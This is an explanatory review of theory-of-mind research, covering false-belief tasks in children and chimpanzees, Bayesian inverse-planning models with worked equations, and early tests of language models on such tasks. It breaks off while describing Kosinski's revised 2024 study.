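# Theory of mind in Bayesian inverse-planning models and in language models

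## What theory of mind is and how false-belief tests measure it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and to use them to predict or explain their behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse. The onlooker cannot see this desire or belief, but together they explain the search and suggest what she will do if the purse is empty. Psychologists have studied this ability in apes and children since the late 1970s. In recent years, they and computer scientists have begun to give the same tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

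### From chimpanzees to false beliefs

The term comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked in the title of a paper whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because anyone who assumes that others have them can use them to predict what others will do. A theory in this sense need not be conscious or put into words.

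Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that, for example, hung overhead or lay beyond the bars. They then froze the tape and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box that stood in his way. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah understood what the man wanted and chose the photograph that showed how to get it. They granted that the experiment could not settle the matter, because Sarah might have been completing a sequence of events familiar from her own life in a cage, or choosing what she would have done in the man's place.

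Philosophers who commented on the paper, including Dennett (1978) in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, saw a further difficulty. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, illustrate it with a piece of chocolate. An observer knows that the chocolate is in a basket and sees somebody looking for food. The observer may well expect that person to look in the basket just because the chocolate is there, without thinking about the person's mind. When people's beliefs are true, predictions based on those beliefs match predictions based on the facts, so a correct answer cannot show which the observer used. The two predictions differ only when the person's belief is false.

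*2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations* (Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett, 2016) retells Dennett's illustration, a puppet show. Punch throws a box around to punish Judy, who he thinks is inside. The children in the audience have watched her slip out, and they squeal with delight at what is coming, which makes sense only if they understand that Punch's belief is false.

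Another commentator, the philosopher Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, proposed an experimental version in which the chimpanzee sees someone turn the key in a lock while the man is not looking. Bennett also objected to Premack and Woodruff's suggestion that an animal might work out what someone wants without considering what that person believes. Behaviour reveals what someone wants only if we assume something about what they believe, and vice versa. Someone who walks past a café may dislike coffee, or may not have noticed the sign.

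### The stories

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into a test for children. In their story, which PsyBlog retells, a boy called Maxi watches his mother put chocolate into a blue cupboard and then goes out to play. While he is away, she uses some of it for a cake and puts the rest in a different cupboard. Children have to say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the blue cupboard, even though the chocolate is no longer there. Psychologists call this design an unexpected-transfer task.

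Each child in the study heard two such stories. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. Poor memory explains little of this, since the 4- to 6-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the first location in only about a fifth of cases.

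Wimmer and Perner then extended the stories so that the character wants either to tell a friend truthfully where the object is or to mislead a rival. A child who remembers that Maxi is mistaken should expect him to send the friend to the wrong cupboard and the rival, by accident, to the chocolate. Children who had answered the first question correctly also got this right 85% of the time, whatever their age. This result is stronger evidence than the pointing alone because it shows the children using the false belief to work out something new.

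In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith devised the simpler version that most people now know, so that they could also test autistic children. Sally puts a chocolate or another desirable object in her basket and leaves the room. Anne moves it to a box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. Autistic children had more trouble with the question than other children of the same mental age.

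An unexpected-contents task doesn't involve moving an object. The experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says Smarties. The experimenter then opens the tube, revealing a pencil, and asks what the child had thought was inside. Younger children typically fail to acknowledge their earlier mistake. In a common variant, the experimenter asks what another child, who has not looked inside, will think the container holds, and children under four tend to name the true contents. Researchers have written versions of both tasks for language models. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes one in which a character finds an opaque bag labeled "chocolate" that contains popcorn.

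### When children pass

Most children begin to pass at around four or five. The age varies between countries, but the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* reports that children everywhere go from consistently wrong answers to consistently right ones. The younger children say that Sally will look where the chocolate really is, rather than guessing.

Deaf children of hearing parents are an exception, often reaching these milestones only in adolescence. The encyclopedia's explanation is that they miss years of talk about what other people think and want. On this account, such conversation helps children develop a theory of mind.

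Some researchers, including Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010), argue that children understand false beliefs long before they can answer questions about them. Their evidence comes partly from experiments that measure how long infants of about 15 months look at a person's actions. Other studies have produced contradictory results, and most researchers still think theory of mind develops in the preschool years.

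### What a correct answer rules out

A child could give the right answer, the basket, for the wrong reason, for instance because it came first in the story. Researchers check for this with a true-belief control, a matched story in which the character knows the facts. Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the chocolate, so the right answer is now the box. A child who always names the first location passes the false-belief story and fails the control. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) note that hundreds of studies have found the opposite pattern in children under four, who fail false-belief tasks but have no trouble with the controls. These children can evidently follow a story of this length and answer a question about it.

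Moll and colleagues' own experiments show that the interpretation of a false-belief result can depend heavily on the control condition. They acted out puppet stories for 2.5-year-olds and filmed the children's faces for signs of tension, such as a bitten lip. In the first experiment, one puppet spitefully spoiled an object that another had left in a box. The children looked tense on 53% of trials when the owner came back unaware of the damage, against 9% when the returning puppet didn't know what the box held. This difference may not show that toddlers understand false belief, because a second group was about as tense when the owner had watched the damage happen (28% of trials) as when the owner was mistaken (31%). The children may just have felt sorry for the victim. When Moll and colleagues repeated the study with accidental damage, children looked tense much more often when the owner had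 a false belief (44% of trials) than when the owner had a true one (6%).

Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues pointed out that a child could pass even the pair of stories without understanding false belief, by reasoning only that Maxi did not see the move and so will get it wrong. With two hiding places, the only wrong place to look is the original one. They therefore added a third box, which stays empty throughout. According to Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs*, young children then chose the original box half the time and the empty one the other half. Fabricius and colleagues conclude that children do not really understand false belief until they are six or seven. The table shows the answers that each way of choosing would produce.

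| How the child chooses | False-belief story, two places | True-belief control | False-belief story, three places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the object is now | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Where the object was at first | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Anywhere but the real place, if the character missed the move | Right | Right | Right half the time |
| Where the character last saw it | Right | Right | Right |

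Researchers also make the tests harder by asking about beliefs about other beliefs. "Where does Maxi think the chocolate is?" is a first-order question because it is about a belief concerning the world. A second-order question is about what one person thinks another person believes. For example, if Maxi sees through the window as his mother moves the chocolate, but she doesn't notice him, he knows where it is while she thinks that he thinks it is still in the blue cupboard. *John thinks that Mary thinks that…* tested children aged 5 to 10 on second-order questions, which children begin to answer correctly about two years after first-order ones. Adults also have trouble when more beliefs are nested this way, and Premack and Woodruff estimated that people grow uncomfortable at about four steps.

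### Why the task is not the ability

After nearly two decades of such experiments, Bloom and German offered two arguments that psychologists should stop treating the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind.

A child can fail a false-belief test for reasons that have little to do with understanding minds. The Sally-Anne story requires a child to follow two characters, remember both where the chocolate was and where it is now, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Simpler wording and memory aids lower the age of passing, but only by six months to a year. Stronger evidence comes from tasks that have the same structure but don't involve beliefs. In one, an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds fail this task too. They also fail when they have to report where a marble is behind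 a screen while a replica in front of the screen shows the marble somewhere else. They may therefore fail because they struggle to set aside the situation in front of them. Older autistic children pass both of these tasks but still fail the false-belief test, so their difficulty seems to be with beliefs.

The other reason is that theory of mind covers far more than false belief. Bloom and German cite an experiment in which two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf while a parent was either in the room or away. When the children later asked the parent for help, they named the toy and pointed to its place more often if the parent had been away. They were adjusting to what the parent knew, about two years before most children pass the Sally-Anne task. Children that young also take part in pretence and recognise what other people are trying to do. Chimpanzees also seem to have only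 part of the ability. Thirty years after Premack and Woodruff's paper, Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but none that they understand false beliefs. The encyclopedia still calls it doubtful that chimpanzees understand false beliefs.

Bloom and German did not want to abolish the task. They thought researchers could learn little from failure, but that success was informative, and that a chimpanzee passing would be big news. They were writing about children and animals, which have not read the test before taking it. A language model may well have read it, so its success is harder to interpret.

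### Language models and the disagreement

A language model is a computer program trained to continue text. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, much of it from the internet, by having it predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. They then train it further to follow instructions and to give the kind of answer that human raters prefer (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The text that a user enters is called the prompt. To give a model the Sally-Anne task, a user enters the story and the question as the prompt and reads the model's answer. A reasoning model has also been trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The term "language model" has broadened, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026)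 also applies it to systems that process images and computer code.

Some language models pass false-belief tasks, although nobody designed them to represent beliefs or desires. This raises doubts about an old assumption about what passing involves. In the classical account, as Hu and colleagues describe it, the "theory" in theory of mind is literally a model of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which an observer uses to infer mental states from actions. Cognitive scientists have since formalized this idea as Bayesian inference. There have always been rival accounts, in which people imagine themselves in the other's place or perceive mental states more directly, but these also describe creatures that live among others and watch them act. Language models have learned mainly from written records of such lives. The dispute is over whether inferring mental states requires an explicit causal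 model of the mind, or whether a system can acquire the ability from text alone.

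## The view that people read minds by inverse planning

The most fully worked-out account of mind-reading as the use of a causal model comes from cognitive scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chiefly Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe, Joshua Tenenbaum and Julian Jara-Ettinger. They propose that an observer has a model of how a sensible person plans. The observer predicts what somebody will do by running the model forwards, from beliefs and desires to actions, and explains what somebody has done by running it backwards, from actions to beliefs and desires. They call the backward use inverse planning, by analogy with vision. Vision has to recover a scene from an image, which reverses what a graphics program does when it computes an image from a description of a scene.

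Working backward from behaviour to mental states is harder because many different mental states can produce the same behaviour. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, give the example of a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns round and runs the other way. She may have realised she was going the wrong way, remembered something she had left behind, or seen someone she wants to avoid. To choose among these explanations, an observer has to consider both how plausible each one was beforehand and how well it accounts for the running, and Bayes' rule specifies how to combine the two.

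In the doctoral thesis *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker (2012) objected that earlier, non-mathematical accounts of theory of mind could not explain why people's confidence in their judgments about others varies. To get a prediction from such an account, psychologists also had to rely on their own intuitions about people, which the account was supposed to explain. A formal model makes predictions without relying on those intuitions, and experiments can show the predictions to be wrong.

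### The principle of rational action

The model assumes that people tend to choose the actions that will most efficiently get them what they want, given what they believe, an idea that Dennett and other philosophers had already described. Infants seem to expect this too. In an experiment by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues, which Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe, infants watched a coloured circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object until they were used to it. The experimenters then moved the obstacle out of the way. The infants looked longer when the circle kept jumping than when it took the direct route, which suggests that the unnecessary jump surprised them. Infants who had seen the same jumps with no obstacle in the way looked equally long at the jump and the direct route.

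In another of Gergely's experiments, infants watched an adult use her forehead to press a box that lights up when pressed. A week later, most of the infants who had seen her do this with her hands free copied the odd movement. When she had been using her hands to hold a blanket around herself, most infants pressed the box with their own hands instead. They acted as if they had reasoned that she must have some purpose in using her head unless her hands were occupied and she had no choice.

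In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) argue that from a young age, people assume others choose goals and actions to get the most reward relative to the expected cost. The cost of an action therefore helps people infer how much someone wants its goal. Somebody who crosses a city for a sandwich probably wants it more than somebody who crosses a room for one. In *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues propose that children also make such calculations, taking into account both what all agents have in common and what is particular to one of them.

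The theory does not require people to be rational. Baker's thesis says that the principle describes what observers expect of others, whether or not others meet that expectation. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) treats human irrationality as evidence for the theory. Psychologists have found many situations in which people choose badly by the standards of decision theory, and most of us find these results surprising. The paper argues that they would surprise us only if we expected one another to choose well.

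### Planning, and planning in reverse

To turn the principle into numbers, Baker and colleagues borrowed the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard formal model of an agent that makes one choice after another. Its parts are:

- a set of states, s, each a complete description of the situation, such as where the agent and the walls are;
- a set of actions, a, open to the agent in each state;
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′;
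- the cost C(a) of each action.

The vertical bar means "given". In golf, for instance, the state includes the hole and the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, and each shot has a cost of 1.

A goal, g, is a state that the agent wants to bring about. For any goal, the modeller can compute the value V(s) of each state, which is minus the total cost that the agent can expect to pay in getting from there to the goal. The value of taking a particular action is then

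Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − C(a)

where Σ means adding up over all the states s′ that the action might lead to. Suppose that every step costs 1 and that the agent is three steps from its goal. A step towards the goal has a Q of −3, if the agent then goes straight there. A step away has a Q of −5, because the agent pays for that step and is then four steps from the goal.

A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest Q. Real people dawdle and make mistakes, so the model uses the softmax choice rule:

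P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

The left side is the probability that an agent with goal g takes action a in state s. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, one computes the right side for every available action and divides each result by the sum of them all. exp(x) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best one. This tolerance for error matters in the backward step because a model that assumed perfect planning would rule out a goal after one stray step, however well the rest of the path fitted it.

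The backward step is Bayes' rule:

P(g | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | g, environment) × P(g | environment)

The last term, the prior, is how probable the goal was before the agent moved. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal, calculated by multiplying the softmax probabilities of the successive steps. The observer computes the product of the prior and the likelihood for every candidate goal and compares the results. To predict what the agent will do next, the observer works out what the agent would do under each goal and averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability of its goal.

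Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe tested such a model on a version of the jumping-circle displays. After paths that went over an obstacle, the model rated the direct route much more likely than a curved one once the obstacle was gone, but it rated the two about equally likely if the same curved paths had occurred with no obstacle. The infants had shown the same pattern. The model's second result arises because an unforced detour suggests a more complicated goal, such as reaching the object by way of a certain spot.

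### Adding beliefs

An MDP assumes that the agent knows the state of the world, so the agent cannot have a false belief. A model built on an MDP would therefore predict that Sally goes straight to the box. The conference paper *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, a student who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wants a book and wrongly believes that the library is open. But he might be almost sure that it is closed and need the book so badly that he takes the chance. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and have come to use the night drop box. Different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same action, so an observer has to infer both together.

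Baker and colleagues therefore replaced the MDP with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state and acts on its beliefs about the rest. Inverting a POMDP gives Bayesian theory of mind (BToM). The table lists its variables.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Sally's story |
|---|---|---|
| s | The state of the world | The marble is in the box |
| o | What the agent observes | Whether she saw Anne move it |
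| b₀ | The agent's belief beforehand | The marble is in the basket |
| b₁ | The agent's belief after observing | The marble is in the basket, or in the box |
| g | What the agent desires | The marble |
| a | The agent's action | Walking to the basket or the box |

A belief in this model is a set of probabilities, one for each way the world might be. When the agent observes something, it updates them by Bayes' rule: its new degree of belief in any state is proportional to its old one multiplied by the probability of making that observation in that state. The softmax choice rule now depends on the belief instead of the true state:

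P(a | b, g) ∝ exp(β · Q(b, a))

Here Q(b, a) is how good action a looks to someone who believes b and wants g. For a single action, the observer's whole inference is

P(b₀, b₁, g, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, g) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, g, s)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. P(b₀, g, s) is the observer's prior over the agent's initial beliefs, the agent's desires and the state of the world. P(o | s), the perception term, is the probability that the agent observes o in state s. In Baker and colleagues' experiments, this depends on what is in the agent's line of sight. P(b₁ | o, b₀) describes how the observation changes the agent's beliefs, and P(a | b₁, g) is the softmax choice rule. If the observer knows the state, they can use the formula to infer the agent's beliefs and desires. If the agent can see the state but the observer can't, the observer can use the same formula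 to infer the state from the agent's behaviour.

### Sally's marble

The false-belief story shows how the parts work together. Sally left her marble in the basket, and Anne has moved it to the box. Let reaching the place where Sally believes the marble is be worth 1 to her and reaching the other place be worth 0, and let β = 2. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that Sally is sure of one place or the other. The probability that she walks to the place where she believes the marble is comes to

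e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88

and she goes to the other place with probability 0.12.

The observer cannot see what Sally believes. If she was away during the move, she very probably still believes "basket", though she might have guessed or heard what Anne did. Call this probability 0.9. She could then walk to the basket because she believes the marble is there, or by mistake while believing it is in the box. Adding the two gives

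0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119 = 0.80

If she does walk to the basket, the observer can use Bayes' rule to calculate what share of that 0.80 came from the belief "basket". The share is 0.985, so the walk has made the observer more confident about a belief that was already likely.

Now suppose Sally stayed and watched. She might have missed the move, so the probability that she believes "basket" is 0.05 rather than zero. The same two sums give quite different results.

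| | Sally was away | Sally watched |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she believes "basket", before she walks | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Probability that she will walk to the basket | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Probability that she believes "basket", if she walks there | 0.985 | 0.28 |

The right-hand column shows the true-belief control, where the model predicts that Sally will go to the box instead of the basket. This change requires no new rule. Sally's desire, reliability and way of planning are the same in both columns. Only what she saw differs, and the perception term accounts for that. If she walks to the basket after apparently watching the move, the model assigns substantial probability to her not having paid attention, but a higher probability to her knowing where the marble is and going to the wrong place.

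The higher β is, the more reliably Sally goes where she believes the marble is. At β = 5, she does so 99% of the time, and the prediction for the story in which she was away rises to 0.89. At β = 0, she walks at random, so the prediction is 0.5 and an observer can learn nothing about her beliefs from her walk. Adding an empty third box, like the one Fabricius and colleagues gave to children, makes little difference. With β = 2, a Sally who believes "basket" goes there with probability 0.79 and to each of the other places with probability 0.11, whereas those children split evenly between the basket and the empty box.

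The example also illustrates numerically Bennett's point that an observer can infer a desire from behaviour only by assuming something about beliefs. Suppose Sally might want either the marble or a doll that everybody knows has been in the box all along, and the observer thinks the two equally likely. Sally walks to the box. If she was away when the marble was moved, the probability that she wants the doll rises to 0.82, because she would probably have looked for the marble in the basket. If she watched the move, the probability is only 0.51, because either desire would have taken her to the box. Inferring a belief likewise requires assumptions about desires. If the observer is certain that the absent Sally wants the marble, her walk to the box lowers the probability that she believes the marble is in the basket from 0.9 to 0.55. If she might have wanted the doll, that probability falls only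 to 0.84.

Before BToM, there was already a Bayesian model of false belief, which the 2011 paper credits to Goodman, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Intuitive Theories of Mind*. That model represented the classic task as a network of causes and effects, with parameters specific to that task. BToM instead derives the probability of each action from planning, so the same model can be applied to a new layout of walls and objects. In the experiments, people therefore see many layouts and make a judgment about each.

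### Goals in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested the simpler model, which leaves out beliefs, in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Participants watched animations of "aliens", shown as small circles, moving through a maze towards one of three places marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. In the first experiment, each of 99 animations stopped partway, and 16 participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. In the second, another 16 saw the path up to one point and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched an alien take up to four paths to a goal and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

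Baker and colleagues compared four models of the alien's goal. In the first, the alien has a single fixed goal, and any deviation from the shortest path is noise. In the second, it can change its goal along the way. In the third, it can make one stop before its final destination. The fourth is a simple rule of thumb that uses only the latest step and picks whichever goal that step led towards. The table gives each model's correlation with participants' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. To avoid favouring the more flexible models, Baker and colleagues set each model's parameters on one part of the data and computed the correlation on the rest.

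| Model | Judging the goal during the walk | Judging it afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best planning model, because most paths pointed fairly clearly to one place and any reasonable method would give the same answer. The methods differed more when the latest step was equally consistent with A and B but the earlier path was not. When an alien had gone round the wall even though a gap would have taken it straight to B, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. They seem to have reasoned about what the alien would have done if it had wanted B. The planning models reproduced this preference, while the rule of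 thumb gave the two places about equal ratings.

The third experiment separates the models much more clearly. Participants came to expect a detour through an unmarked spot when earlier paths had made a large detour through it, and they grew more confident as they saw more such paths from different starting points. They did not come to expect one when an obstacle explained the bend in the path. Baker and colleagues had found the same gradual shift in earlier work, in which 16 people watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese. The Bayesian explanation is that a goal with an extra stop is less probable at first, but each further detour would be an unlikely coincidence if the stop were not part of the goal.

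A different planning model best matched the participants in the third experiment, so a sceptic could object that with enough variants, one was bound to fit. Baker and colleagues responded by testing which model best explained the aliens' movements themselves, without reference to the participants. In each experiment, the same model did best on both tests. An ideal observer who had seen all the paths in an experiment would therefore have settled on the kind of goal that people appeared to be assuming. This is a good answer, although Baker and colleagues still chose which kinds of goal to compare.

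### Beliefs and desires at the food trucks

The 2017 study is the main test of the full model. Its animations show a hungry student leaving an office to find lunch on a campus that has parking spots for two food trucks. Three different trucks might park there, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican. In one scenario, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, turns back and eats at the Korean one. Viewers judge that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. Because the Mexican truck never appears in the animation, viewers can work out that the student wants it only by attributing a false belief to the student.

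In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's participant pool saw 73 such scenarios, which varied the buildings, the starting point, the path and the trucks present. For each scenario, they rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and how strongly the student had initially believed that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

Baker and colleagues made two simpler models by removing parts of BToM. One, TrueBelief, assumes that the student always knows where the trucks are. The other, NoCost, assumes that walking takes no effort, so a long detour is no stronger evidence than a short one. They also built MotionHeuristic, which doesn't represent mental states and relates ratings directly to cues such as movement towards a truck. These are the models' correlations with people's average ratings in this experiment and in a second one, in which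 people had to work out where the food was.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief failed to match people's judgments about the student's beliefs because it cannot represent a mistaken student. It also did worse on their judgments about the student's desires, as one would expect if people infer the two together. Removing the cost of walking, as NoCost does, also weakens inferences about beliefs, because the model then has no basis for inferring that a student who went out of the way to look behind the building expected something worth having there.

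MotionHeuristic matched people's belief ratings as well as BToM did, so this part of the experiment does not show that people used a model of the mind. Baker and colleagues reply that MotionHeuristic's predictions fell mostly into two clusters and missed the finer differences in people's ratings. It also needed ten weights fitted to the ratings, and it was the worst of the four models on desires. BToM's correlation of 0.91 on desires mostly reflects its success in telling seven types of scenario apart. The 73 scenarios fall into these types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Desire ratings hardly varied within a type, and BToM did not predict the small differences that remained. Belief ratings did vary within types, and BToM captured some of that variation.

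Some of the model's finer predictions were also right. When an animation stops just as the student rounds the building and pauses, people who see a truck parked there take the pause as a slight sign that it isn't the one the student was hoping for. If the spot is empty, they infer nothing from the pause about which truck the student wanted. BToM predicts both judgments, though Baker and colleagues gave it no rule about pauses.

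The 2011 paper had already reported most of this experiment. It describes the same 78 original scenarios and a group of participants with the same composition, including one man whom the researchers excluded because he had not understood the instructions, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmations. The earlier paper adds a comparison with a model whose student has beliefs but never updates them after looking around. On the 54 scenarios that the paper analyses, this model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for BToM. The model could fit a student who turned back only by starting the student with very odd beliefs. This is direct evidence that updating beliefs from what the student sees matters to BToM's success.

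In the second experiment of 2017, participants knew less than the person they were watching. Researchers recruited 200 Americans online and analysed the answers of 176. Three food carts (Afghani, Burmese and Colombian) stood in the north, west and east of a building, but participants could not see which cart was where. They knew that the person preferred Afghani to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, that the Afghani and Burmese carts might each be closed, and that the person would keep searching until they found the best open cart. Participants rated how likely each of the six possible arrangements was, using only the person's path.

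In one path, the person starts at the entrance, where they can see the north cart, walks west, and then goes back to eat at the north cart. Most participants worked out the complete arrangement. The person must have found the Afghani cart closed in the west, because they would have eaten there if it had been open, and would have gone on to check the east if the west cart had been a different one. They then settled for their second choice, so the Burmese cart is in the north and the Colombian one is in the east. BToM gives the same answer by computing what the person would do in each of 24 possible worlds (six arrangements, with each of two carts open or closed) and comparing these plans with the actual path.

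Over 19 such paths, BToM's correlation with people's ratings was 0.91, while that of MotionHeuristic, now with 48 fitted weights, was 0.61. The estimates for the simpler models are imprecise because there were few paths, but each one's range lies entirely below BToM's. This result is stronger evidence than the belief ratings in the first experiment, because the model that represented what the person saw, believed and wanted best predicted participants' answers even though nobody had asked them about the person's mind.

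### What the programme claims

The classic false-belief question requires much less than these experiments do. In the Sally-Anne story, the child learns what Sally did and did not see, and it is fairly obvious what she wants. The child then has to reason forwards from Sally's belief to where she will look, choosing between two places. In the food-truck study, participants saw only actions and had to reason backwards to beliefs and desires. They also had to rate the strength of each, and BToM predicts both those strengths and the most likely answer. A child or a machine could get every Sally-Anne question right without being able to do this. On the inverse-planning view, however, both abilities use the same model. According to Jara-Ettinger's *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, people predict actions by simulating the model and infer mental states by inverting it.

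Supporters of this view claim that people's judgments about beliefs and desires constrain each other as the equations describe, but not that people consider every combination of belief and desire at once, as their computer program does. The 2017 paper suggests that people might guess at either the belief or the desire, use that guess to infer the other, and then revise the first guess. Baker accepts in his thesis that listing every possible goal, as the maze models do, will not be feasible in realistic settings.

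Inverse planning is also compatible with a version of the rival account, in which people imagine themselves in the other's place. The 2009 paper points out that an observer could run their own planning backwards instead of using a separate theory of how others plan, and the equations would be the same. Baker's thesis nevertheless leans towards a separate theory, following Saxe's argument that people often overestimate how rational others are. If we predicted others by running our own minds in their situation, our predictions should include our own lapses.

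These participants were all adults, so the results do not show at what age children begin to make such inferences. The displays all showed somebody moving through a simple space towards something to reach or eat, and much of what adults attribute to one another cannot be shown this way. In their 2017 paper, Baker and colleagues give the example of a man called Harold, who thinks the morning star is less beautiful than the evening star, and much less beautiful than Julie wants him to think she is. They say that people need language to represent beliefs like these, and they leave open whether BToM can be extended to them.

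## The view that language models have acquired theory of mind

Baker and colleagues left open whether anyone could extend BToM to beliefs that people need language to represent. Language models instead start from language, without a built-in model of the mind. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski proposed that these models may have acquired theory of mind as a by-product of getting better at language. His claim started a debate that is still going on.

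### Why predicting text might be enough

People often write about what others think, want and wrongly believe. A program can continue such writing better if it can distinguish these mental states from one another and from the facts. For example, if a story stops just as a man comes home and looks for his cat, the best guess at the next words depends on where he thinks the cat is.

Kosinski argued more generally, in an interview for Dolan's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), that a program that predicts people's words must model their reasoning, personality and emotions as well as their grammar, because what they write reflects all of these. On this view, language models are "in essence, models of the human mind".

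As precedents for unplanned abilities, Kosinski notes that networks trained to process images have learned to count and that language models have learned arithmetic and translation. Deaf children of hearing parents develop theory of mind late, which suggests that it depends partly on language.

This is a good reason to expect theory of mind in a sufficiently accurate predictor of text, but it does not prove that training produces it. Training rewards correct predictions however the program arrives at them, so the program may instead learn simpler regularities in the wording if they work nearly as well. Kosinski therefore tried the tests that psychologists use with children on language models.

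### The first results

In the February 2023 preprint, Kosinski tested nine models on 40 stories, half unexpected-contents tasks and half unexpected-transfer tasks. The classic stories were probably in the models' training data, so research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote new ones. For each story, a model had to complete three sentences, one about the facts and two that depended on the character's belief. It then did the same for a reversed story, in which, for example, a bag's label and contents were swapped. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if all six completions were right.

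The earliest models solved almost none of the tasks. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in November 2022, solved all 20 unexpected-transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 unexpected-contents tasks. Kosinski compared this to the performance of nine-year-olds. Such comparisons depend heavily on which study of children one uses. In the preprint, Kosinski equated an earlier model's score of 70% with the performance of seven-year-olds, but in a revision the next month he equated the same score with that of six-year-olds.

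Two checks suggested that the model was following the stories. When Kosinski shuffled the words of a story 10,000 times, GPT-3.5 gave the right set of answers for only 3% of the shuffled versions of one story and 11% of another, so the presence of certain words was not enough to produce the right answers. He also gave the model a story one sentence at a time. When John put his cat in a basket, the model gave an 80% probability that he would look for it there. The probability fell to 10% when Mark moved the cat to a box while John watched. It rose again when John moved the cat back, and stayed high when Mark moved the cat again after John had left.

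Kosinski concluded that either something like theory of mind had emerged in these models, or a program can solve the stories without it by using unknown patterns in their language. In the second case, he argued, psychologists would have to re-examine decades of research, because people might be using the same patterns.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a test can measure different things in different groups. A four-year-old has heard few stories about misplaced objects, while a language model has processed a vast number, so a pattern that helps the model may not be available to the child. Kosinski replies that both children and models develop the ability through exposure to such stories.

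### A stricter test

The preprint had no separate true-belief controls. Kosinski added them and corrected flaws that reviewers had pointed out in the stories. The revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2024. Each of its 40 tasks had a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four.

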